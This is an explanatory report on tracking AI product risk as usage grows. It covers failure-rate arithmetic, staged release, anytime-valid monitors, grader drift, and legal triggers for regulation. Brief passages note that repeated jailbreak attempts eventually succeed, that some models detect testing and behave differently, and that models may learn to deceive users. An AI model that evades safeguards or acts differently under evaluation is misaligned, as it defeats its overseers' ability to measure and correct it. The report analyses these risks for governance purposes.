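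Growth can also make a product safer if its maker learns from failures and corrects them. ChatGPT gave forbidden help with non-violent wrongdoing in 31 of every 100,000 replies with GPT-5, and in 11 with GPT-5.4. Over the same releases, the rate for forbidden sexual content rose from 69 to 110 per 100,000. A firm that multiplies last year's failure rate by next year's queries could therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of failures.

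The number of ordinary queries is a poor measure of the risk from attackers, because attackers repeat and adapt their attempts. If a trick for getting around a model's safeguards works 1% of the time, somebody who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also drop the queries that fail, improve the ones that nearly work and share those that succeed. Jones and colleagues excluded such adaptation from their experiments. A firm's ability to notice and block repeated attempts may matter more than the number of ordinary queries.

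Failures also differ in severity. Suppose that the clinic assistant makes a harmless ranking error on one message in 10,000 and misses a heart attack on one in ten million. Ten million messages would then produce roughly 1,000 harmless errors and one missed heart attack. If the assistant became ten times as likely to miss a heart attack, the total would rise only from 1,001 to 1,010, too small a change to notice amid normal variation.

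Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, want evaluations to link the severity of a behaviour to its probability. Their method estimates how likely a model's answers are to exceed a chosen level of severity. They tested it on overlong and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are seldom dangerous. The probabilities varied greatly with the model and the kind of prompt, so a failure rate measured for one product may not apply to another that uses the same model.

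Agents complicate the count further because one request can involve many steps. If each of s steps has a failure probability q, and the steps are independent, the whole request fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^s, or about sq when sq is small. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note that a typical agent run can include hundreds of tool calls. With 200 steps and a failure rate of one in a million per step, about one request in 5,000 fails, so a million requests produce about 200 failures, compared with one if each request had a single step. Real steps are not independent, though, because an agent may correct an earlier mistake or build on it and make it worse.

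Testing agents is also harder, since a realistic test could do the damage it is meant to prevent. Nubank's simulations replace tools that could change a customer's account with imitations, and *Screen Before You Serve* acknowledges that this leaves the tools' side effects untested. The clinic assistant will have the same problem when it starts booking appointments, because a test with an imitation calendar will not show what happens when a real one fills up.

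## How can an organisation track risk while its product grows?

A test result goes out of date as a product's users, queries and features change, so a growing company needs a routine that it can repeat. For the maker of the clinic assistant, one round could look like this:

1. Choose the harms that matter most, such as a heart attack that the assistant ranks as routine.
2. Choose quantities that would reveal the harm early, such as how often nurses move a message up the list.
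3. Set a threshold for each quantity, and decide what to do if the quantity crosses it.
4. Release the product or new feature to a small group of clinics.
5. Measure the quantities there.
6. Re-estimate the risk for the next, larger group, whose patients may be different.
7. Widen the release, pause it, repair the product or withdraw it, then start again.

The firm has to set the thresholds before it sees the results. Otherwise it can always choose ones that it has already met.

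Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company cannot choose an indicator for a harm it has not thought of, so it also needs open-ended evidence, such as complaints.

### Pairing risks with controls

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the third step from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The framework is meant for frontier developers, but other companies can use the same logic.

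A company first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then turns the tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. The risk indicator is a measurement that stands in for the risk, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous skills. The control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by how often users get around them each month. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own.

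Campos and colleagues give an example, which they describe as fictional:

- **Tolerance:** a chance of less than 1% per year that the model causes economic damage above $500 million. (They write "below", evidently by mistake.)
- **Risk indicator:** a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.
- **Control indicator:** security level 3, on a scale of how well a company protects its model from theft.

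If the model's score reaches 60%, the company must have security level 3 or stop development until it does. Any two of the score, the security level and the accepted risk determine the third, so a company with weaker security would have to stop at a lower score or accept a higher risk.

The weak point is the link between the test score and the damage. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. They admit that such links are still hard to establish. The example therefore shows what a rule should contain, but not why to choose 60% over 40%.

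A product builder can use its product's reach as a risk indicator. On the earlier figures, the clinic assistant makes one dangerous ranking per million messages and receives 200 messages a day from each clinic. Suppose the firm tolerates ten uncorrected errors a year. With 137 clinics, it expects about ten errors a year, so it needs no checks to stay within that limit. With 5,000 clinics, it expects 365, so nurses have to catch at least 97% of them. The firm could measure the share they catch by placing invented emergencies low in the ranking and counting how many the nurses find.

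This rule becomes stricter with growth only because the firm's tolerance is a number of errors per year. If the firm tolerated one uncorrected error per ten million messages, nurses would have to catch 90% of errors at any size. Campos and colleagues prefer a limit per unit of time for AI. But they also cite US aviation rules, which allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so the permitted number of failures rises with air traffic. A yearly limit makes more sense for harms that a society can absorb only a few times, while a limit per use suits harms that affect one patient at a time.

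Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the risk tolerance. They also recommend watching for changes outside the company, such as criminals using language models more. A risk register lists the person responsible for each risk, its level before and after safeguards, its indicators and the next actions.

### Growing in stages

Staged release limits how many people a mistake can reach before the company notices it. By the rule of three, after a stage without a serious failure, a next stage with twice as many queries could still produce about six failures, and one with ten times as many could produce about 30. The company can choose the size of the next stage based on how many failures it could tolerate. If even one failure would be unacceptable, no stage is small enough, and the company needs other evidence, such as forecasts from test data.

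The calculation holds only if the next users resemble the previous ones, but the first customers are often the most enthusiastic and the best prepared. The maker of the clinic assistant should therefore include some difficult cases early, such as a cancer clinic. Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear. A missed diagnosis may come to light months later, so a week without complaints is weak evidence that no diagnosis was missed.

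The firm can compare clinics that have a new feature with clinics that do not yet have it. If urgent messages increase at both during a flu outbreak, the firm can see that the feature did not cause the increase.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose the firm tests every day whether its error rate has risen, using the usual 5% significance level. Each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If each test uses only that day's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. If the firm retests all the data collected so far, the tests share data, so the chance grows more slowly. It still reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced checks and approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely. After enough false alarms, staff may start to ignore real alarms.

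Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor valid if the chance that it *ever* raises a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. The company can then check after every message and stop the test whenever it likes.

These tests work like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that a product fails more than once in 1,000 messages. Each failure doubles her money, and each message without a failure multiplies it by 0.998999. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × 0.998999 = 1, so she breaks even on average. If the rate is lower, she loses money on average. In both cases, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, by Ville's inequality (1939), so if the company raises an alarm when she reaches $20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.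 Statisticians call her running balance an e-process.

The alarm takes time to respond to a real change. If the failure rate doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the gambler needs about 8,000 messages, including about 16 failures, to reach $20. If the rate doubles from one in a million to two in a million, she still needs about 16 failures, but they take about eight million messages to appear. A firm that handles a million messages a day would get that alarm after about eight days, but one that handles 10,000 a day would wait more than two years. Different bets would change these figures, but no method can detect a small change in a very rare event from a few messages. Because disasters are so rare, a company has to watch for milder and more frequent warning signs.

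Growing products also break some of the assumptions behind simple monitors. A product's users may change without the product becoming less safe, and *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a good alarm should ignore such changes. The company may also change the product every week. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that earlier risk monitors were valid only for one fixed model, and proposes a monitor that runs across successive versions without resetting.

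It can also be difficult to find out whether each answer was right, which may require a doctor's opinion. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of true labels with many that another model predicts. In long conversations, the timing of an alarm matters too, so *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures the share of a conversation that passes before a correct alarm. It also measures the share of safe conversations that the monitor wrongly flags.

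### When the grader changes

Many companies have a language model grade their product's answers, because people cannot read them all. If the grades fall, the product may have become worse, or the grader's supplier may have updated it without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell these two causes apart.

In Li's method, a cheap model grades every answer and a stronger model grades a sample. The stronger model also regularly regrades a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Changes in the product cannot affect this set, so if the gap between the model's grades and the human grades changes, the stronger model's grading must have changed.

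One group of e-processes tracks the product's grades, and another tracks the gap. If the gap alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, the method attributes the problem to the grader. Otherwise, it attributes the problem to the product.

Li tested this on two public datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, and any change came after item 300. The fixed set had 200 answers, and the grader regraded one of them for every five new items.

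| Result | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms when nothing changed, with a standard test repeated after every observation | 75% of runs | 67% of runs |
| False alarms when nothing changed, with Li's test of the grader | 3% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Supplier's newer model replaced the grader, and the method blamed the grader | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Grader received stricter instructions, and the method blamed the grader | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
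| Product became worse, and the method blamed the product | 41 of 60 runs | 56 of 60 runs |

The method is much better at avoiding false alarms than at finding every real decline. On the assistant answers, it failed to identify almost a third of the declines in the product. Li had confined each decline to one topic. In a related test, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline. A company that tracks only average quality could therefore miss serious harm to a small group of users.

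In half of the runs with stricter instructions, the product also became worse, and blaming the grader still counted as correct. Li chose this rule because a changed grader makes the product's grades unreliable. A company that gets a verdict blaming the grader should have the product's answers graded again before concluding that the product is fine.

The method cost about 64% as much as having the stronger model grade everything. Spending less on the fixed set can cause false alarms about the product. With only 50 answers in the set and one regrading for every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed a change in the grader to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant answers. The changes to the grader in the table were real, but Li introduced the declines in the product artificially. The results are good evidence against repeated standard tests, but weaker evidence of how well the method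 would work on live traffic.

### A model of hidden risk

*CENTRY*, the statistical method mentioned in the first section, is more ambitious because it aims to infer the source of a risk and automatically change the product in response.

CENTRY's hidden state has four parts. One changes quickly and describes the current interaction between the product and its surroundings. The other three change slowly and represent risks from the product's data, hardware and model. None of the four can be observed directly, so CENTRY represents each with a bell curve. The centre of the curve is the best estimate, and the width shows how uncertain that estimate is.

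CENTRY repeats a cycle for every interaction. It predicts what the product will do, then calculates the "surprise", which is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened. It revises the bell curves to fit the new observation, converts each slow part into a rating between 0 and 1, and compares the ratings with preset limits. If a rating is above its limit, CENTRY changes the product's settings. The paper calls this a "regulatory action", but it is unrelated to law. Finally, CENTRY updates its own parameters, choosing values that explain the observation well and stay close to its earlier estimates. It also estimates how the action will change the hidden risks, and the next cycle starts from that estimate.

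The paper gives the example of an assistant that provides clinicians with information about medicines. When asked about taking two medicines together, it confidently answers that no special monitoring is needed and cites no source. CENTRY had given an answer this unusual a probability of 4%, so the answer's surprise is −log 0.04, or 3.2, above the limit of 2.5. Exceeding the limit only flags the answer for investigation, because how unexpected an answer is doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

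The revised bell curve for data risk has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The data risk rating is the probability that the hidden value is above zero. That probability is 0.977, which is above the limit of 0.3. The ratings for hardware and model risk are only 0.011 and 0.036. CENTRY therefore disables an unreliable source of documents and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

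Under the example's assumptions, the hidden value after this action equals 0.3 times the old one, minus 0.55, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.18. The new mean is 0.3 × 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.40. The new variance is 0.3² × 0.25² + 0.18² = 0.038, which gives a standard deviation of 0.195. The predicted rating falls to 0.02, so the action should work according to CENTRY.

All these numbers are assumptions. The paper does not test CENTRY on real or simulated data, and leaves experiments to future work. A rating of 0.977 does not mean a 97.7% probability of harm. Connecting the ratings to actual sources of risk would require records of past problems with known causes, and a new company has few of these.

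The paper proves many guarantees, but they depend on conditions that would be hard to check. One guarantee is that all three risks stay within their limits over a chosen period with, for example, 95% probability. If a company makes daily estimates for 30 days and divides the remaining 5% equally among the 90 combinations of risk and day, each risk may have at most a 0.056% chance of exceeding its limit on any given day. The company would have to show that its estimates of such small probabilities are accurate, although it never observes the risks themselves.

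CENTRY is also a poor fit for tracking growth. The paper's definition of risk includes how many people a harm could affect, but the hidden state doesn't include the number of users. If the clinic assistant behaved the same way at 50 clinics and at 5,000, its ratings could be the same. For now, a product builder would learn more from a few simple indicators and a count of its users.

### Evidence from real use

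All of these methods are limited by the quality of the data they receive. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the practical problems in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with government, industry and academic experts. They divide monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system works as intended, keeps running, serves its users well, resists attacks, follows the rules and benefits society. The report collects experts' opinions, so it is a good guide to the kinds of problems but does not measure how common they are.

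Usage logs are the most detailed evidence, but they are often scattered across several companies' servers. They may also contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent. One solution is to report only general patterns, as Anthropic's tool Clio does for conversations with its models. This protects users but leaves out detail. Rao and colleagues note that Clio cannot determine for certain what users intended, and that chat data do not show a system's full effects on society.

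Users can report harm that leaves no trace in the logs, but a workshop participant warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Some users do not know that they can report a problem, and others find it too much trouble. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a rise in complaints is still a good reason to investigate.

Public incident databases let a company learn from others' failures. The OECD, the non-profit Partnership on AI and MIT each run one. Rao and colleagues report that the databases use different criteria, and a workshop participant said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. According to *CENTRY*, incidents linked to the United States are well represented, while harms in many poorer countries are less visible. The databases can help a company find kinds of harm it has overlooked, but dividing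 their entries by the number of users would not give a meaningful failure rate. They are also poor at capturing harm spread thinly over thousands of people, a gap that matters particularly for systemic risk.

Outside testers may find problems that a company's own staff miss, but participants said that third-party evaluations are often done only once. A product builder can at least run the same test conversations whenever its supplier updates the model, and compare the answers before moving customers to the new version. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so good test results do not replace evidence from actual use.

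Experts have not agreed on how often to assess risk. Campos and colleagues want frontier developers to re-evaluate their models after set increases in training compute and at fixed intervals. The fixed intervals are needed because new tools can make an unchanged model more capable. A product builder could similarly assess risk on a regular schedule and after any event on an agreed list.

Organisations still have little guidance on these questions. Ziosi and colleagues leave monitoring and review out of their survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable. They warn that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers do not yet understand well.

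### An illustrative case: a companion app

Suppose a company buys access to a language model and builds an app where people talk to a fictional friend. The app grows from 10,000 to 50 million users, and the company then adds memory and payments. The numbers that follow are invented.

A hypothetical chat app sends each user 20 replies a day, and one reply in ten million encourages a person in crisis to harm themselves. With 10,000 users, the app sends six million replies a month and has a 55% chance of getting through a month without such a reply. After a month with none, the company could conclude only that the rate is probably below one in two million. If the app then grew to 50 million users, it would send a billion replies a day. A rate below one in two million would still allow up to 500 harmful replies a day, and the true number would be about 100.

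If the company pauses at 100,000 users for a month, it can expect about six harmful replies. It would then probably discover the problem before reaching a million users, provided it recognised the replies as harmful.

At 50 million users, the app can also harm people who do not use it. Suppose an update makes the invented friends seem cold, and one user in 10,000 calls a crisis line that night. That is one extra call if the app has 10,000 users, but 5,000 if it has 50 million, enough to keep other callers from getting through. The share of users affected is the same, but the crisis line has a fixed number of staff. This is a clearer case of systemic risk than the individual harmful replies.

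A user count would alert the company to both problems, but it would miss most of the other changes that call for a new assessment:

| Change | Visible in the user count? | Why reassess? | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 50 million users | Yes | Rare failures happen daily, and one fault affects everyone at once | Harmful replies at each stage; effects of a sudden outage or update |
| More teenagers among the users | No | The same reply may do more harm | Estimated ages, and results for each age group |
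| Supplier replaces the model | No | Old test results may no longer apply | The same test conversations before and after |
| Average use rises from 20 to 100 replies a day | No | Users may become dependent, and failures may increase fivefold | Hours of use, especially at night |
| Memory | No | Harm can build up over months, and the app stores users' secrets | Simulated relationships lasting many weeks; protection and deletion of data |
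| Payments | No | The company can earn money from users' attachment, and mistakes can cost them money | Spending by the heaviest users; refunds and complaints |

Memory and payments also need a joint test. An app with both features can learn that a user is lonely on Sunday evenings and choose that time to sell them something. Testing each feature separately would not reveal this.

The company could set a paired threshold for this risk. If the top 1% of spenders account for more than 30% of all spending, the app must refuse to sell anything in at least 99% of test conversations with a distressed user. Until it does, the company keeps payments switched off for new customers.

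Much of the harm would still not be visible in the logs. If a user stops seeing friends, the only sign may be more time spent in the app. When a user dies, the messages stop, as they also do when someone loses interest. The company could interview some current and former users, and ask crisis lines and doctors whether they have noticed a pattern.

Privacy limits what the company can learn from users' conversations. Suppose its staff see only topics that at least 1,000 users have discussed. When the app has 10,000 users, a problem that affects one user in 1,000 would involve only ten people, so staff would not see it. At 50 million users, the same problem would involve 50,000 people and staff would see it, but a problem that affects one user in 100,000 would involve 500 people and remain hidden. The company could let a few trained reviewers read conversations that an automatic filter flags,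 if it tells its users so, but the reviewers would see only what the filter catches.

Staff who are rewarded for growth may misread even accurate data. More hours per user could be a sign of dependence, but a growth team would probably report it as a success. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have reasons to pass on good news, so senior managers may hear only a small part of what they need to know about risks. They recommend a senior risk officer who challenges the managers' decisions but does not make them.

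Rewarding staff for low risk figures can also backfire. If bonuses depend on few conversations being flagged, staff can earn them most easily by making the filter less sensitive. The company can guard against this by having someone outside the team regularly send invented crisis conversations through the app and count how many the filter flags.

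## Should duties depend on the company, the model, the use or the risk?

A company can choose to track risk as its product grows, but a law that requires tracking must specify what triggers that duty. Lawmakers have four main options. The trigger can be a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI; a feature of the model, such as its training compute; the purpose for which people use the product; or the risk itself, whoever creates it.

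### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for company-based rules, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They draft an illustrative law for any organisation that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broad, general-purpose models would count towards this threshold. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

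Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with drugs and banking. US law mostly regulates drugs one at a time, because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. It regulates many banks and insurers as companies, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking, since a developer's products change quickly and a weakness in one of its systems can spread to the others.

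Some dangers also come from a firm's conduct, and no test of a model would reveal them. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent this. Two models can also be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone, for example if one is a skilled agent without knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weak model with that knowledge.

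Basing duties on the company also avoids having to define a "new model". Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a rule that applies to each new model needs a test for how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report on dangerous capabilities in any of their systems, both at regular intervals and before any major decision that could increase the danger. These duties would apply however a company distinguished one model from another.

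Finally, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that few officials understand frontier AI, and that a high spending threshold directs those officials' attention to the firms where it matters most. The threshold also spares start-ups.

These are good reasons to give frontier developers company-wide duties, but they do not show that other companies need none. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim otherwise. They leave out AI built for narrow tasks and admit they have no very good answer for serious risks from systems behind the frontier.

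One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples could also justify duties for companies outside the frontier. They describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and organisations use, and note that an attack on it could make countless other systems fail even if the model cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. Because this risk depends on how widely the system is used, the example supports a spending threshold only if the most widely used systems belong to the biggest spenders. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that to be the case for the foreseeable future, but a company that builds a hugely popular product on somebody else's model would be an exception.

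### What compute thresholds measure

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the EU's rules this way, with compute bringing a model under the rules and the model's capabilities then determining how strict the safeguards must be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden is low, because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

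*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using compute as the main trigger even for halting development, because tests of dangerous capabilities can miss failures that nobody has anticipated. Compute is also known before training starts, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main counterexample is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it had learned to reason before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing regime bases duties on the computing a model uses to answer. It lists fine-tuning and extra computing for each answer as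 ways to reach frontier capabilities below a training threshold and, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, adds reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an existing model.

Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data or compute used in failed training runs. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all its use might count as training. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently and disagree about whether a model exceeds it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

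A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 20 months, which is the difference between the EU's threshold and California's. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be far from the frontier by then. Developers can also distil a large model into a small one that keeps much of its ability but may stay below the threshold.

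The EU's law allows for these problems, since the compute figure creates only a presumption. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the figure to matter more in practice than this suggests. The AI Office cannot examine every general-purpose model, so it needs a simple cutoff or a short list of companies to watch. A short list works only while a few well-known firms make all the leading models.

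Spending shares some of these weaknesses. As training becomes cheaper, a laboratory can reach the same capability with less money and less compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that a developer can also trade one for the other, because machine-generated data costs less than data written by people but takes a lot of compute, while human writing takes none. Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft also counts only research aimed at abilities comparable to typical human cognition, so somebody would have to decide which projects have that aim. Money and compute both measure the effort that went into a system, not what it can do or how many people depend on it.

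### What rules on use can and cannot reach

Use-based rules put duties on particular applications and leave developers free to build what they like. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this burdens far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare.

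On their reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They accept that a court might reject this reading as absurd. The employer in their example is also a small business, and they say the bill exempted small businesses that use AI. The example therefore shows the danger of a vague definition more than a flaw in all use-based rules. A short list of uses, such as the EU's, would avoid much of the problem.

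A more basic problem with placing duties on users is that some dangers are built in during training. If a model has learned to deceive people, a duty on its users would fall on the wrong party, because they can hardly detect the deception and may be its first victims.

Use-based rules suit harms that depend on the decision a system makes, such as discrimination in lending. Maldonado wants to keep laws on such harms separate from laws on catastrophic risk, so that the "frontier" category does not become a catch-all. But a list of uses does not account for how many companies use the same system. A lending tool is on the list whether one bank uses it or a hundred do, but if a hundred use it, they could all wrongly refuse the same applicants.

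### The case for following the risk

The argument for basing duties on risk starts from the principle that the law should treat like risks alike. If two products are equally likely to cause the same harm, the victims are no better off when the maker is small. A small firm's size doesn't make its product safer, though lawmakers may still have other reasons to adjust its duties, such as the cost of compliance.

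Hacker and colleagues reject the idea that only the most advanced models can create systemic risk. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants "frontier" defined by dangerous capabilities, with a federal institute keeping the definition up to date. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. A test result is the natural threshold for preventing misuse, while a measure of impact, such as the number of commercial users, is the natural one for preventing large-scale disruption.

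Cheap systems can become dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company-level thresholds because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. They add that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by measures such as number of employees.

Large companies may run harmless products. A threshold based on total revenue or staff would catch a supermarket chain trying out a chatbot. This objection is much weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI. But the DeepSeek example still applies, because a capable laboratory can spend less than $1 billion a year.

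Companies can also split or move their spending. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on defining frontier AI in 2023, recall that when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers broke large transactions into smaller ones. They made the point about compute, but it applies equally to money. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Their reply is convincing for a developer that divides its research among subsidiaries, but less so for a company that lets independent partners do the expensive work, or that waits for an open model and spends its own money only on improving it.

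### Problems with measuring risk first

A trigger based only on risk is circular, because someone has to assess a company's risk before a regulator can tell the company to assess it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls risk thresholds the ideal way to decide when a developer needs more safeguards, but says they are still immature. It uses compute thresholds as the filter, and capability and risk thresholds to guide what should happen next.

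The trigger for a duty affects when a developer can know that the duty applies. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training, but can measure capabilities only after development and impact only after release. If a company has already trained a model when it learns that a rule on training data covers it, it can no longer follow the rule for that model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a risk trigger can also reward a company for not looking for dangers. For example, if a test costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of revealing a danger that brings duties costing $5 million, testing costs the company $1.6 million on average, while not testing costs nothing. If the regulator tests one model in five itself and fines companies whose dangers it discovers, the fine has to exceed about $22 million, on top of the duties, for testing to be cheaper. The calculation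 leaves out lawsuits, reputation and conscience, which also give companies reasons to test. But the public relies heavily on developers' own research into these risks, so even a moderate incentive against doing it could do harm.

A New York City law requires employers to publish audits of certain automated hiring tools, but in effect lets each employer decide whether its tool is covered. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, but outsiders could not tell which. Bommasani and colleagues cite this study as a reason to prefer thresholds that outsiders can verify.

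The third problem is legal uncertainty. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government testing of some models before release. According to the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". Developers may ask the government whether a model is covered, but they cannot check for themselves. The think tank IAPS adds that the order does not specify which factors will count or how much of the assessment will become public.

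Duties that depend on a model's capabilities are technically difficult to define. Nguyen notes in *The AI Security Executive Order Is Finally Here* that a model's abilities change with the software around it. A rule that sets a capability threshold must therefore specify which tools and how much computing power testers should assume.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would cover a wide range of models. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the bill as covering any model, or system combining models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on seriously dangerous tasks. A board at the US standards agency NIST would design and update the tests for such performance, and providers of covered models would have to give the NSA access at least 21 days before release. Because many models can gain abilities from cheap additions,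 "could be modified" might include almost any capable open model, but a narrower phrase would miss the abilities that downstream developers add.

### Three possible answers

Lawmakers could give every company that sells AI products a small duty that does not depend on risk. In the example above, suppose every company has to run the test, and the regulator checks one in five for a record of it. A company without a record pays a fine and still has to run the test. The fine now needs to be only about $6.4 million, because it applies whether or not the model is dangerous. Checking for a record is also easier than testing a model.

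EU product safety law works in a similar way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that manufacturers declare their own products safe, but must base the declaration on tests against common standards, keep the documents and accept legal responsibility. Only high-risk products need an outside assessor. AI has few agreed standards, so an AI company could satisfy such a duty with an easy test. A universal duty is more useful if it requires companies to report facts they already have, such as their suppliers and number of customers.

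A second answer is to use triggers that outsiders can see, such as a model's reach or reported incidents. A company has users whether or not it counts them, and a court case or news report can reveal an incident that the company never investigated. Reach is a fairly good sign of how much damage a failure could do, but a poor sign of how likely a failure is. It also fails for open models, whose developers may not know who uses them, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. Incidents are direct evidence of danger, but they come after the harm. That may still be early enough to prevent most of the damage from a risk that builds up through many small harms, but not from a biological weapon.

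Finally, a regulator could have the power to designate a company or model that falls outside the usual thresholds. This would remove much of the incentive to avoid looking for risks, because the regulator could look for itself. The EU's AI Act gives this power for models, and treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign of high impact. The power would not normally cover a companion app built on someone else's model, however many users it had, because the app would have no model of its own to designate.

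Designation needs a regulator with enough experts to identify the cases, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about scarce expertise applies here too. Designation is also less predictable than a numerical threshold. A law can make it more predictable by publishing the criteria, giving the company a hearing and delaying the new duties. These safeguards take time, so they suit slow-moving risks better than sudden ones.

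### Combining triggers

Most serious proposals combine these approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider a law that would apply to any developer with at least one model above 10^26 operations and then regulate the whole company. They call this a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps the problems of counting compute. In a note, they also accept that a trigger for models with clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if lawmakers draft it cautiously. Goemans and colleagues see rules for companies as one layer alongside rules for models, systems, agents and cloud services.

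The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, combines three triggers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tiers:

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
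| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework; yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Duties under the FRONTIER Act would depend partly on risk. A covered company would set its own risk thresholds and test its models against them, and the commerce secretary could temporarily suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the bill "risk-based", but risk would affect a company's duties only after the company had passed the compute threshold.

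The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses some of the objections to spending triggers. It counts affiliated companies together, and it counts spending regardless of how the company accounts for it. The 36-month window also covers developers that spend steadily. One that spends $400 million a year would pass $1 billion after two and a half years but would never meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's annual threshold.

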